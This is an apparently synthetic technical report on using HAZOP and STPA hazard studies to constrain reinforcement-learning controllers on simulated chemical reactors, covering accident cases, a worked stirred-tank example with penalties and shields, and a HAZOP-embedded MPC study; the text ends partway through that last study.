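# STPA and HAZOP studies of reinforcement-learning controllers on simulated chemical processes

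## Hazard studies, learned controllers and simulated plants

A hazard study is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm. Chemical engineers usually carry one out as a HAZOP (hazard and operability study), in which a team goes through a plant section by section and asks what would happen if a flow, temperature or pressure departed from its intended value. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a newer method that treats an accident as a failure of control, in which a human or automatic controller gave a command that was wrong in the circumstances or gave none when the plant needed one.

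Reinforcement learning (RL) produces a controller without anyone writing down its rules. A program called the agent tries actions on a process, receives a numerical reward after each, and learns by trial and error a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions that earns a high total reward. In most recent work on chemical processes, the policy is a neural network and the process is a computer simulation of a reactor, a distillation column or a whole benchmark plant. Designers could use a hazard study to identify situations the controller must never cause, and use the simulation to test whether it causes them.

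### HAZOP

Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, dates HAZOP to the 1970s and attributes its success mainly to its simplicity and to its use from very early in a design. In the procedure described in the US Department of Energy's (2004) handbook on process hazard analysis, people from design, engineering, operations and maintenance divide the plant into nodes, each a vessel, a line or a small group of these. The team may miss something if a node is too large, but nodes that are too small make the work tedious and put causes on different pages from their consequences. For each node, the team writes down the design intent, which is what the equipment is for and how its process variables should behave.

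A guideword combined with a process variable gives a deviation, which is a departure from the design intent. For example, "no" and "flow" give "no flow", and "more" and "temperature" give "high temperature". The handbook lists seven guidewords: "no", "more", "less", "part of", "as well as", "reverse" and "other than". Guiochet's list, adapted from the international standard IEC 61882, adds "early", "late", "before" and "after", which are useful wherever the order of operations matters.

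For each deviation, the team agrees on the possible causes, the consequences, and the safeguards between them. It describes the consequences as if active protection, such as relief valves and automatic trips, had failed. It therefore lists a relief valve as a safeguard but does not describe the consequences as milder because of it. Where the safeguards seem too weak, the team recommends an action.

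A real accident supplies the material for one row of such a worksheet. On 19 December 2007 a batch reactor at T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, burst while making a petrol additive. The explosion killed four people and injured 32. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigated, and the CSB's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) names insufficient cooling as the only credible cause. The board found no evidence that the company had ever performed a HAZOP, according to ioMosaic's *Lessons In Chemical Process Safety* (2023), a consultancy's review. Reconstructed from the board's findings, a row for the reactor's cooling jacket might have looked like this:

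| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Node | Cooling jacket of the batch reactor, with its water supply and drain |
| Design intent | From about 182°C, inject water into the jacket and let it boil off, carrying away the heat of reaction |
| Guideword and variable | "No" + flow |
| Deviation | No cooling water in the jacket |
| Causes | Supply valve fails closed; drain valve fails open; compressed-air system that moves the valves fails; scale blocks the pipe |
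| Consequence | Thermal runaway: the batch heats itself faster and faster until the reactor bursts |
| Safeguards | Rupture disk set at 400 pounds per square inch; backup water on site, but not immediately available to the operator |
| Recommendation | Second, independent water supply; rupture disk set at 75 pounds per square inch; written procedure for loss of cooling |

The recommendations are inferences from the board's analysis, and the one about the rupture disk shows how much information a single cell can contain. In laboratory tests the recipe produced two reactions, the intended one beginning at about 177°C. Above about 199°C, the sodium in the batch started to react with the solvent, and the pressure rose at about 32,000 pounds per square inch (psi) per minute. The board thought that once this second reaction had begun, a relief device set at 400 psi was unlikely to have saved the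 reactor, whatever its size. A disk set at 75 psi would probably have vented the batch during the intended reaction.

A team can only fill in the consequence column if somebody knows the chemistry. In November 2024 a reactor making caramel colouring exploded in Louisville, Kentucky, and killed two people. Its vent valve had failed closed, and "no flow" in a vent pipe is one of the simplest deviations. But according to the CSB's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026), the staff did not know that the sugar ingredient could decompose so violently, and nobody had sized the cooling or the emergency relief for it. The relief system would have had to be four times larger. The site had also failed to conduct hazard reviews. When a HAZOP team finds a realistic cause but doesn't know its consequence, it can record the consequence as unknown and ask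 for a study. The first row of the Department of Energy's example, on a hydrogen fluoride supply line, ends that way.

The drawback is the time these studies take. The same handbook allows one to three days of meetings for a simple system and one to four weeks for a complex one, plus preparation and writing-up. Guiochet adds that the number of combinations grows rapidly if analysts go into too much detail, and that the whole study depends on which variables they chose at the start.

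### STPA and the reactor with two valves

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) starts from accidents in which no component broke. In one, the Mars Polar Lander's software shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface because sensors in the landing legs gave a false touchdown signal as the legs unfolded. Engineers knew the sensors did this, but nobody had included it in the software requirements. Leveson and Thomas class HAZOP among the methods that follow chains of events and so tend to miss such interactions, though that description is open to dispute.

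STPA has four steps. Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* applies them to a hypothetical chemical plant where a toxic catalyst flows into a reactor. The reaction creates heat and pressure, and water and a condenser provide cooling.

The analysts first define the purpose of the study. They list the losses that the people concerned find unacceptable, and then the hazards. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. A toxic release is a hazard even if the wind usually carries it away from the town, because the wind may change. For the reactor, Thomas lists two losses, deaths from toxic exposure and economic loss. The two hazards are the release of the toxic chemical and the inability to make the product, "chemical X". The analysts then restate each hazard as a safety constraint, so "plant releases toxic chemicals" becomes "plant must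 not release toxic chemicals".

Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of what controls what and what information comes back. In the example, an operator starts and stops the process through a computer, which opens and closes a water valve and a catalyst valve.

The third step is the search for unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe in four ways:

- the controller does not give it, and a hazard follows;
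- the controller gives it, and a hazard follows;
- the controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- the controller stops it too soon or keeps it up too long.

Leveson and Thomas maintain that these four are provably complete. A well-written entry names the controller, the type, the command, the context that makes the command unsafe, and the hazard it leads to. The context carries most of the weight. Closing the water valve is an ordinary thing to do; closing it while catalyst is flowing is not. Thomas's table for the reactor has ten entries:

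| Command | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close water valve | | While catalyst valve is open | Before catalyst valve closes | |
| Open water valve | When catalyst valve is open | | More than X seconds after catalyst valve opens | Stops opening too soon, with catalyst valve open |
| Open catalyst valve | | When water valve is not open | More than X seconds before water valve opens | |
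| Close catalyst valve | When water valve is closed | | More than X seconds after water valve closes | Stops closing too soon, with water valve closed |

Negating each entry gives a constraint on the computer. The computer must open the water valve whenever the catalyst valve is open, must not open the catalyst valve unless the water valve is open, and must open the water valve within X seconds of the catalyst valve opening. Someone who knows how fast the reactor heats up has to supply X.

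All ten entries concern the toxic release. The cell for never opening the catalyst valve is empty, although keeping the valve shut would cause the other listed hazard, a failure to produce chemical X. A controller could therefore meet every constraint derived from this table by never opening the valve. A human programmer would be unlikely to write such a controller, but a learning algorithm rewarded mostly for avoiding trouble might well arrive at one.

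The valves in the example are also either open or shut, while an RL agent more often sets a coolant valve somewhere between 0 and 100% open. For commands that specify an amount, Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to also look for contexts where the command is too small, too large or in the wrong direction.

In the last step, the analysts write loss scenarios, which explain how the harm would come about. Some scenarios explain why a controller takes an unsafe control action. Its hardware may fail, another controller may send it a bad input, its control algorithm may be flawed, or its process model (its internal picture of the plant) may be wrong. For example, the computer may send "open" to the water valve, get no signal back, treat the valve as open anyway, and open the catalyst valve. Other scenarios start from a correct command that the plant does not carry out because a valve sticks or a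 wire is loose.

STPA is a worst-case analysis, so analysts may not exclude an unsafe control action just because a safeguard would catch it. It is also iterative, in that an unsafe control action matching none of the listed hazards is a sign that the list is missing one.

Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, call it much cheaper than the traditional methods, and Thomas cites a study of the US ballistic missile defence system that took two people three months. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to software with machine-learned parts, describes the method as labour-intensive and dependent on experts. Both descriptions could be accurate if the traditional methods cost even more.

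### Reinforcement learning on a process

Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control*, set out the basic loop. At each time step the agent receives the state of the process. For a stirred-tank reactor, a continuously fed and well-mixed vessel, that might be a temperature and a concentration. The agent chooses an action, such as a coolant flow, the process moves to a new state, and a reward comes back. Training pushes the policy towards a large return, which is the sum of future rewards with distant ones counting for less:

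$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Designers can base the reward on cost, distance from a target value, safety or anything else they can compute. A simple reward for the reactor would be $R = -(T - T_{\text{target}})^2 - c\,q$, which penalizes deviation from the target temperature $T_{\text{target}}$ and the use of coolant $q$ at price $c$. The temperature term penalizes ten degrees too cold and ten degrees too hot equally, though an engineer who has read about T2 would distinguish between them.

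*A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the control problem to a grid of temperature and concentration levels. From medium temperature, the action "high coolant" has a 90% chance of taking the process to low temperature; otherwise, a disturbance leaves it at medium. After enough attempts, the agent learns which action yields the most reward in each cell. Real processes have too many states for such a table (a distillation column may have hundreds of state variables), so a neural network replaces it.

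The usual alternatives to RL are older methods such as proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control and model predictive control (MPC). A PID controller computes its output from the gap between a measurement and its target. MPC uses a mathematical model of the plant to repeatedly optimise the next stretch of actions, and can include limits on temperature or pressure. RL is sometimes combined with these methods. Among the applications that Bloor and colleagues survey, some agents tune PID controllers and others set schedules for a lower-level MPC system. An agent that moves a coolant valve gives different commands from one that adjusts the settings of the valve's controller, so analysts would have to write a different table of unsafe control actions for each.

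Agents train on simulators because data from a real process are expensive, and because trial and error on a live reactor would include the errors. The simulator is a function

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, d_t)$$

that computes the next state from the present state $x_t$, the action $u_t$ and a random disturbance $d_t$. Designers can vary $d_t$ widely during training, which makes a policy sturdier against noise, shifting feed quality and badly known parameters. But as Bloor and colleagues point out, all of this is uncertainty inside a known model. Whether $f$ itself resembles the plant is a separate matter, and no amount of variation in $d_t$ settles it.

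Safety limits usually enter as probabilities. Bloor and colleagues write them as

$$\mathbb{P}[x_t \in \mathbb{X}_t] \ge 1 - \delta_t,$$

meaning that at each step the state must stay inside the permitted region $\mathbb{X}_t$ with a probability of at least $1 - \delta_t$. Take a temperature limit, a step of one minute and $\delta_t = 0.01$. Over an eight-hour shift of 480 steps the condition allows, on average, 4.8 minutes above the limit. Much of constrained RL is looser still and satisfies its constraints only in expectation, which Bloor and colleagues consider insufficient for most engineering systems. An STPA constraint allows no such budget. "Must not open the catalyst valve when the water valve is not open" corresponds to $\delta_t = 0$, and anyone who translates it into an RL problem has to decide how much of that to give up.

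### Why a learned policy is awkward for both methods

Much of a hazard study still applies when the controller changes. Opening the catalyst valve without water is equally dangerous whether a neural network or a person does it. Leveson and Thomas say the context of an unsafe control action must describe the true state of the plant, not what the controller believes, so the two-valve table holds for any controller with those four commands. HAZOP's deviations and consequences are likewise properties of the plant.

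The causes of an unsafe action are harder to find when the controller is a neural policy. When an ordinary program opens the wrong valve, an analyst can find the condition in the code that allowed it. A neural policy consists of thousands of numbers or more, and an analyst can read them all without finding one that stands for "water valve open". STPA's last step separates the control algorithm from the process model. Leveson and Thomas identify a process model even in a PID controller, whose three settings reflect assumptions about how the process responds. A network trained end to end mixes the control algorithm and the process model in the same weights. *RL-STPA* (2026) accordingly finds that STPA's steps map clearly onto engineered components but need reinterpreting for trained neural policies.

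HAZOP has the same problem in the column of its worksheet that lists causes. The Department of Energy notes that most studies trace causes to components, such as a particular control valve failing open. But a policy can shut the coolant valve at an unusual combination of temperature and concentration without any component failing. The team could write "controller error" as the cause, but it could not say when to expect one.

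A policy's behaviour depends on the conditions it encountered in training and on what the reward measured. At T2, the chemist who developed the process ran about 110 test batches in a one-litre reactor and, by his own account, never went above 193°C. The CSB found the second, violent reaction at about 199°C. A simulator fitted to the chemist's data would have omitted that reaction, and an agent trained on it could have learned to run hot because high temperatures had no bad consequences in the simulation. The reward can similarly mislead the agent by leaving something out or weighting it wrongly. When designers change the reward and retrain, they get a new policy, so analysts need to recheck what they had established about the old one's behaviour.

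STPA copes with human operators, even though nobody can read their logic either. Leveson and Thomas treat a person's decision-making as a control algorithm shaped by training, procedures and past experience. In a loss scenario, training data and reward could play the same role for a learned controller. The analogy holds up to a point, but an operator can explain a decision when asked, and can be suspicious of a rising temperature that no training exercise included.

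### From hazard to tested controller: five links

Applying a hazard study fully to a learned controller takes five connected steps, which can also be used to assess individual studies.

1. **Analysts find the hazards systematically.** They work through nodes and guidewords, or through control actions and the four ways each can be unsafe. A temperature limit copied from an earlier paper may be perfectly sensible, but it is not the product of a hazard study.
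2. **They derive safety constraints from those hazards.** Each constraint traces back to a row or an entry, and the X in "within X seconds" has a value.
3. **Designers enforce the constraints on a learned controller.** They may subtract a penalty from the reward when the agent breaks one, or add a shield, a separate check that blocks or corrects an action before it reaches the plant.
4. **They test the result on a simulated chemical plant.** The simulation has to be capable of producing the hazard in question. A reactor model with only T2's first reaction in it could not.
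5. **The findings go back into the hazard study.** If a test turns up an unsafe action that nobody had listed, the analysts add it and look for the hazard or the scenario they missed.

Few papers combine a hazard study, a learned controller and a simulated plant, and there may be none on chemical processes. Most lack either the hazard study or the learned controller, or have both but for something other than a chemical plant.

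## A worked example: from a hazard table to a penalty and a shield

This example uses a small reactor with a single control to trace a hazard from a worksheet to a constraint, then to a penalty and a shield. The equations and parameters below come from a textbook. The hazard tables, the shield and the numbers derived from them are illustrations made for this report, not results from a published study.

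### The reactor

A liquid containing a reactant flows into a stirred tank. The reactant turns into product and gives off heat, and a cooling jacket carries heat away. The agent has one action, which is to set the coolant temperature $T_c$. Two balances describe how the reactant concentration $c$ and the reactor temperature $T$ change:

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{q}{V}(c_f - c) - k(T)\,c$$

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{q}{V}(T_f - T) + 209.2\,k(T)\,c + 2.092\,(T_c - T)$$

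$$k(T) = 7.2\times10^{10}\,e^{-8750/T}\ \text{per minute}$$

The feed arrives at $c_f = 1$ mol/L and $T_f = 350$ K. It flows at $q = 100$ litres per minute through a volume $V$ of 100 litres, so $q/V$ is 1 per minute. The factor 209.2 is the temperature rise, in kelvins, if 1 mol/L reacted with no cooling, and 2.092 per minute sets how fast the jacket brings the reactor towards the coolant temperature. Both follow from the physical constants in *Exothermic Continuous Stirred Tank Reactor*, a CBE30338 course notebook that takes the constants from the process-control textbook by Seborg, Edgar, Mellichamp and Doyle. *Control invariant set enhanced reinforcement learning for process control* (Bo, Yin and Liu, 2023) trained RL agents on a reactor with the same parameters.

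The operating point is 350 K and 0.5 mol/L, with coolant at 300 K. $k$ is almost exactly 1 per minute there, so the reaction uses up reactant as fast as the feed replaces it. The reaction heats the tank at 104.6 K/min and the jacket cools it at the same rate.

This balance is unstable. If the temperature rises by 1 K, the reaction speeds up and adds 7.5 K/min of heating, while the jacket and the feed together add only 3.1 K/min of cooling. The faster reaction also consumes reactant, which reduces the extra heating to 3.7 K/min once the concentration has settled to its new level, but this still exceeds the extra cooling. Linearising the two equations gives growth rates of +2.83 and −0.45 per minute, and the positive rate makes a small deviation double about every 15 seconds.

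With 300 K coolant the reactor has two other steady states, at about 324.5 K and 370 K. According to LearnChemE's *Multiple Steady States in a Non-Isothermal CSTR*, the middle of three steady states is always unstable. If nobody adjusts the coolant, a reactor that drifts downwards settles at 324.5 K with most of its reactant unused. One that drifts upwards shoots past 370 K, because that steady state is also unstable.

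### Three HAZOP rows and four unsafe control actions

Suppose the people running this reactor name two hazards: the reactor exceeds 370 K (an assumed limit), and the reactor fills with unreacted feed. Three rows of a HAZOP on the tank and its jacket could then look like this:

| Guideword and variable | Causes | Consequence | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "More" + coolant temperature | Chiller fault; agent sets the coolant too warm | Coolant at 305 K heats the reactor at 10.5 K/min to begin with, and ever faster after that | Limit $T_c$ according to the state of the reactor |
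| "More" + feed temperature | Fault in the feed heater | Feed at 360 K heats the reactor at 10 K/min to begin with, and ever faster after that | Alarm on feed temperature; train and test the agent with hot feed |
| "Less" + reactor temperature | Agent overcools; feed too cold | Reaction dies down near 325 K and leaves about 0.88 mol/L unreacted, enough to heat the tank by some 180 K if it all reacted without cooling | Limit on time at the coldest setting; restart procedure |

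In the last row, the reactor is cold but still hazardous, because the unreacted feed in it can release heat when it reacts later. This hazard is easy to overlook, and an agent that has learned only to avoid high temperatures would let a lot of unreacted feed build up.

Bloor, Torraca and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment that corresponds to the row on feed temperature. Using *PC-Gym*, a free collection of simulated process-control problems, they trained two agents on a stirred-tank reactor whose feed temperature jumped to a random value between 330 and 370 K. They then tested both at 375 K, just outside that range. The agent that had coped better in the earlier tests overreacted, and the reactor temperature spiked.

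STPA's four types of unsafe control action give one entry each for the command "set the coolant temperature":

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Agent does not lower $T_c$ when the reactor is above 352 K and heating | Above 370 K |
| Given | Agent sets $T_c$ too warm to stop the heating when the reactor is above 352 K | Above 370 K |
| Wrong time | Agent lowers $T_c$ only after the coldest coolant can no longer stop the heating | Above 370 K |
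| Wrong duration | Agent keeps the coldest coolant on after the reactor has fallen below 350 K | Unreacted feed |

The 352 K threshold is a choice that defines "hot" while still letting the agent warm the reactor when the reactor is at or below its operating point.

### Turning "too warm" into a number

The second entry, "coolant too warm while the reactor is hot", becomes a constraint once "too warm" has a value. Coolant is too warm if the temperature keeps rising. Setting $dT/dt \le 0$ in the heat balance and solving for $T_c$ gives

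$$T_c \le T - \frac{209.2\,k(T)\,c - (T - 350)}{2.092} \qquad \text{whenever } T > 352\ \text{K}.$$

At a concentration of 0.5 mol/L the limit tightens quickly as the reactor warms:

| Reactor temperature (K) | Heating rate with 300 K coolant (K/min) | Warmest permitted coolant (K) |
|---|---|---|
| 352 | 9.8 | 295.3 |
| 354 | 21.8 | 289.6 |
| 355 | 28.7 | 286.3 |
| 356 | 36.3 | 282.7 |
| 358 | 53.5 | 274.4 |

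A simple shield evaluates this formula before each action. If the agent selects 300 K coolant when the reactor is at 355 K, the shield sends 286.3 K instead, and the temperature stops rising.

The last row of the table requires coolant that may be colder than the chiller can supply. If the chiller can go no lower than 280 K, the permitted coolant temperature falls to that minimum when the reactor is at about 356.7 K. Above that reactor temperature, no command can stop the heating immediately. Bo and colleagues allowed coolant between 285 and 315 K, and with a minimum of 285 K the reactor temperature limit is 355.4 K.

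A reactor above 356.7 K may still cool down, because the reaction uses up its reactant. In simulations of the two balances with the coolant held at 280 K, a reactor starting at 358 K and 0.5 mol/L peaks just below 360 K and then cools. One starting at 359 K passes 370 K after about 17 seconds and 400 K some ten seconds later. The point of no return for the 370 K limit therefore lies between 358 and 359 K. A limit that triggers only at 370 K would act far too late, because in the second simulation the reactor is still heating at about 75 K/min at that temperature, even with the coldest coolant on from the start. The reactor problem in *PC-Gym* divides 25 minutes into 60 steps of 25 seconds, so an agent working at that pace might not act again between 359 and 370 K.

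Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) describe this situation in general terms in *Safe Value Functions*. Failure is already unavoidable from some states that have not yet failed, so a controller that enters one will eventually break a rule that forbids only failure. The controller has to stay inside the smaller region from which some sequence of commands avoids failure forever. Control engineers compute such regions as control invariant sets.

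The boundary also depends on concentration. At 0.6 mol/L, even the coldest coolant can't halt the heating above about 353 K, compared with 356.7 K at 0.5 mol/L. A shield that checked only temperature, with a threshold calculated for 0.5 mol/L, would let the agent warm a reactor that the coolant could no longer stop from heating.

### A thermometer that reads two degrees low

A sensor error can make the shield pass an unsafe command. Suppose the reactor is at 356 K but the sensor shows 354 K. The shield calculates a coolant temperature limit of 289.6 K and passes any command up to that value, but the true limit is 282.7 K. With coolant at 289.6 K, the reactor heats at about 14.5 K/min, even though a safe command was available and both the agent and the shield worked as designed.

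In STPA this is a loss scenario in which a controller, here the shield, has a wrong process model. The shield belongs in the control structure next to the agent and needs its own table of unsafe control actions. The error also delays the alarm. If the concentration stays near 0.5 mol/L, the shield first has no permitted command when the reading reaches 356.7 K. The reactor is then at 358.7 K, within the range where reaching 370 K becomes unavoidable.

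One remedy is a safety margin. *Robust MPC with Zone Tracking* (Huang, Liu and Huang, 2023) uses a similar approach on a simulated stirred-tank reactor, aiming the MPC controller at a smaller zone inside the permitted one so that a disturbance of limited size cannot push the reactor out. Here the shield could add 2 K to every reading. At a reading of 354 K, it would then require coolant at 282.7 K, which is correct for a true temperature of 356 K.

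The margin causes a problem when the sensor is accurate. Because a reading of 350 K could now mean 352 K, the constraint has to apply from the operating point, where it requires coolant no warmer than 295.3 K. If the reactor really is at 350 K, that coolant cools it at 9.8 K/min and sends it towards the cold steady state, in which it is full of unreacted feed. The safeguard against the first hazard therefore leads to the second, and an analyst would notice this only if both were on the list.

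### How large a penalty has to be

Designers could also let the agent send any command, then subtract a penalty from its reward when the reactor breaks a limit, but choosing the size of the penalty is difficult.

Suppose that running the reactor a little hotter earns 20 extra reward per episode, and raises the chance of a violation during the episode from 0.1% to 1%. With a penalty $p$ charged once per violation, running hotter costs $(0.01 - 0.001)\,p$ on average. It stops paying only when

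$$p > \frac{20}{0.009} \approx 2{,}222.$$

In this example, an agent that maximises reward would risk a penalty of 1,000 to gain 20. A penalty of 2,222 is enough only for this particular trade-off. If a smaller temperature increase earned 5 extra reward and raised the chance of a violation from 0.1% to 0.15%, deterring it would take a penalty of more than 10,000. To choose $p$ in advance, a designer would need to know these probabilities, which are usually unknown until somebody has trained the agent and counted the violations.

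Discounting raises the threshold further. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty for a violation 200 steps into the episode shrinks to 13% of its nominal size. If the extra reward of 20 is already a discounted sum, the nominal penalty would have to exceed about 16,600.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) derives a sufficient penalty for a stricter setting, in which an unsafe state is permanent and costs $C$ at every step from then on. Suppose a fatal action leads to such a state within $H$ steps, and ordinary rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. After the fatal action, the agent can at best collect $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps and then $-C$ for ever. A safe action guarantees at least $r_{\min}$ for ever. Comparing the two sums shows that the safe action is better if

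$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}.$$

The required penalty $C$ increases with the time a hazard may take to produce its consequence. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, $C$ is 0.11 when the consequence follows within 10 steps and 1.73 when it may take 100.

Massiani and colleagues prove a more general result for deterministic systems, which is that some finite penalty always makes the best policy safe, and any larger penalty also works. They add that the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute. They warn that choosing an enormous one instead can lead to poor exploration and numerical trouble, and *ROSARL* (2023) similarly notes that penalties that are too large can lengthen training. For algorithms that also reward the agent for keeping its actions varied, such as soft actor-critic, *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves only that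 a large enough penalty makes the chance of a violation as small as the designer likes, but not zero.

Experiments on simulated reactors fit this picture. In the *PC-Gym* study, the designers wanted the reactor to stay between 321 and 327 K and used the reward

$$r_{\text{con}} = r - \lambda \sum_i \max(0, g_i),$$

where $g_i$ is the amount by which the agent breaks limit $i$ and $\lambda$ was 1. The measured probability of a violation fell from 0.0727 without the penalty to 0.0003 with it, while an MPC controller with perfect knowledge of the process had none. The paper defines this probability as a share of episodes, but the comparison it plots has 50 runs, in which even one bad episode would be 2%. Both figures match a share of time steps, with 218 violations in 3,000 steps before and one after. If that reading is right, one run in 50 still broke a limit. The temperature range also lies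 around the cool steady state of the textbook reactor, where runaway is not the main worry.

Bo and colleagues set a harder task at the unstable operating point, where the agent had to keep the reactor between 345 and 355 K. The reward was 10,000 for each step that ended in the region from which the reactor could still be kept within its limits, and −1,000 for each step that ended outside it. Over 20 training runs, the trained agents left the region in 8.42% of test episodes on average, ranging from 0.02% in the best run to 13.9% in the worst. All the runs used the same reward and reactor, so the penalty alone did not determine how safe the agent became.

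### Setting a violation rate instead of a price

Constrained optimisation lets the designer state the acceptable probability of a violation, $\delta$, and leaves the price to the algorithm. A common version uses a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ and trains the agent on

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{return}] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{P}[\text{violation}] - \delta\big).$$

While the agent breaks the limit too often, the algorithm raises $\lambda$. When violations fall below the budget, it lowers $\lambda$ again.

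In the example with 20 extra reward, suppose $\delta = 0.5\%$. The best policy within this budget runs hot in four episodes out of nine, because 0.1% plus four ninths of 0.9% is 0.5%. It earns 8.9 extra reward on average. The multiplier settles at 2,222, as before, because at that penalty running hot and running cool give the same reward after the penalty is subtracted. The designer no longer has to guess the multiplier, but the agent now uses the whole budget, because running hot more often earns more reward.

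Other versions, such as Constrained Policy Optimization, restrict each policy update directly. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, considered that method unsuitable for machinery that must never cross a limit, because it too meets its constraints only in expectation. *ROSARL* similarly objects that designers often set the permitted cost so high that violations remain unacceptably frequent. A cost budget is better suited to minor problems, such as product slightly off specification, than to hazards such as a reactor bursting.

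### Shields before and after the agent's choice

A shield blocks unsafe actions whether or not the agent has learned to avoid them. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, introduced shields to RL in the form most later work follows. They compute the shield before training from a formal statement of what must never happen and a simplified model of how the surroundings can behave. An algorithm treats the problem as a game against surroundings that behave as badly as the model allows, and finds every state from which the controller can still win. The shield blocks an action only if it could lead out of those states.

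One of their examples is close to process control. A tank holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second when the inlet valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The shield refuses to open the valve when the level is above 93 litres. This limit follows from the worst case, in which three seconds of full inflow and no outflow add 6 litres, and did not have to be written into the specification. It is the counterpart of acting at 356 K rather than 370 K. The shielded agents also learned the task considerably faster than the unshielded ones.

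A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. The reactor's shield, as described so far, acts afterwards. When the agent requests 300 K, the shield replaces this with 286.3 K. A shield that acts beforehand would give the agent the permitted range, 280 to 286.3 K, and let it choose within that. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a review by several of the people who developed the method, compares the two. Filtering beforehand leaves the decision with the agent but requires a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Correcting afterwards works with almost any algorithm, but it can confuse learning because the agent requests one action and receives the reward for another. The review recommends crediting the reward to the action that reached the plant.

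Alshiekh and colleagues do this too, and consider also scoring the action the agent originally requested, either by punishing it or by giving it the same reward as the action that replaced it. With either method, the shield has to stay on after training. An agent whose bad requests never had bad consequences may keep making them, and punishing those requests does not guarantee that the agent has stopped.

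Dalal and colleagues designed a corrector for actions that vary continuously, such as a coolant temperature. Their safety layer sits on top of the policy network and finds the permitted action closest to the one the agent chose:

$$\min_a \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a - \mu(s)\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bar c_i(s) + g_i(s)^\top a \le C_i.$$

Here $\mu(s)$ is the agent's choice, $\bar c_i(s)$ is a measured quantity such as a temperature, $C_i$ is its limit, and $g_i(s)$ is a small neural network's estimate of how much the action will change that quantity in one step. The network learns this from logged data, so no physical model is needed. If at most one limit constrains the action at a time, the solution takes three lines of code. With a single action like $T_c$, the solution cuts the agent's choice off at the limit, as the reactor's shield does.

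Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks, two with a ball and two with a spaceship that had to stay away from walls. Over ten training runs on each task, agents with the safety layer never touched a wall, while agents with penalties did so in a significant share of episodes under all six settings tried. But the layer predicts only one step ahead, and the researchers say they intended it for systems where actions have fairly short-term consequences. They also moved each limit inwards a little to allow for inertia. The short horizon and the small margin might both be inadequate for the reactor. At 359 K no single correction is enough, and a designer would have to add a term to the formula for how the temperature changes by itself, which is most of the problem in an exothermic reactor.

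Shields can also work with probabilities, since no plant model can rule out every valve failure. Such a shield blocks an action if even the safest continuation would leave too high a risk of failure within a set number of steps. Könighofer and colleagues show that this rule allows risk to accumulate. In their example, the limit is a 10% chance of failure over four steps, and one of the two available actions carries a 10% risk each time it is taken. The shield permits this risky action at every step because taking it once and then switching to the safe action would keep the future risk within the limit. An agent that always takes the risky action has a 34% chance of failing over the four steps.

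Any shield's guarantee holds only relative to its model. Könighofer and colleagues state that if the model leaves out something that matters for safety, the shield will not protect against it. The reactor's shield assumes one reaction, perfect mixing and a coolant temperature that changes instantly. It would not detect a second reaction like the one at T2. If the jacket responded slowly, the shield would set the right coolant temperature, but the coolant would reach it too late.

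The designer also has to decide what happens when no permitted action is left. Könighofer and colleagues suggest a predefined fallback, such as braking a vehicle or landing a drone. For the reactor, shutting off the feed would stop the supply of reactant, but with the tank at 359 K it would also remove some of the cooling, because the feed enters at 350 K. With the coolant at 280 K and the concentration at 0.5 mol/L, closing the feed valve raises the initial heating rate from about 21 to 30 K/min. The fallback is itself a control action, so the designer needs to ask the same four questions about it as about the others.

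## HAZOP findings built into the controller of a simulated styrene reactor

In *Model Predictive Control with Safety Constraint Embedded in Hazard and Operability Study*, Marques and Alvarez (2023) carried out a small HAZOP on a simulated polymerisation reactor, turned its recommendation into an inequality, and built that into the reactor's control software. Few published studies get from a hazard worksheet to a working controller on a chemical process. The controller uses model predictive control (MPC), with no neural network or reinforcement learning.

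### The reactor and its worksheet

The plant is a 3,000-litre stirred tank that makes polystyrene. Styrene flows in at 378 litres per hour, along with 459 litres per hour of benzene as a solvent and 108 litres per hour of initiator solution, which starts the polymer chains. At these rates the liquid stays in the tank for a little over three hours, so faults develop slowly. In the textbook reactor of the previous section, it stays for one minute. The reaction gives off heat, and a cooling jacket keeps the reactor at about 323.5 K (50°C). The controller adjusts the flows of initiator and coolant to regulate the reactor's temperature and the viscosity of the product.

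The HAZOP has three deviations, all with the guideword "higher": higher feed temperature, higher initiator concentration, and higher coolant temperature at the jacket inlet. Marques and Alvarez simulated the reactor without a controller at four values of each variable, and all three deviations raised the reactor temperature. The HAZOP therefore lists their consequences in a single entry: the reaction speeds up, the jacket warms, the viscosity falls, and thermal runaway may follow.

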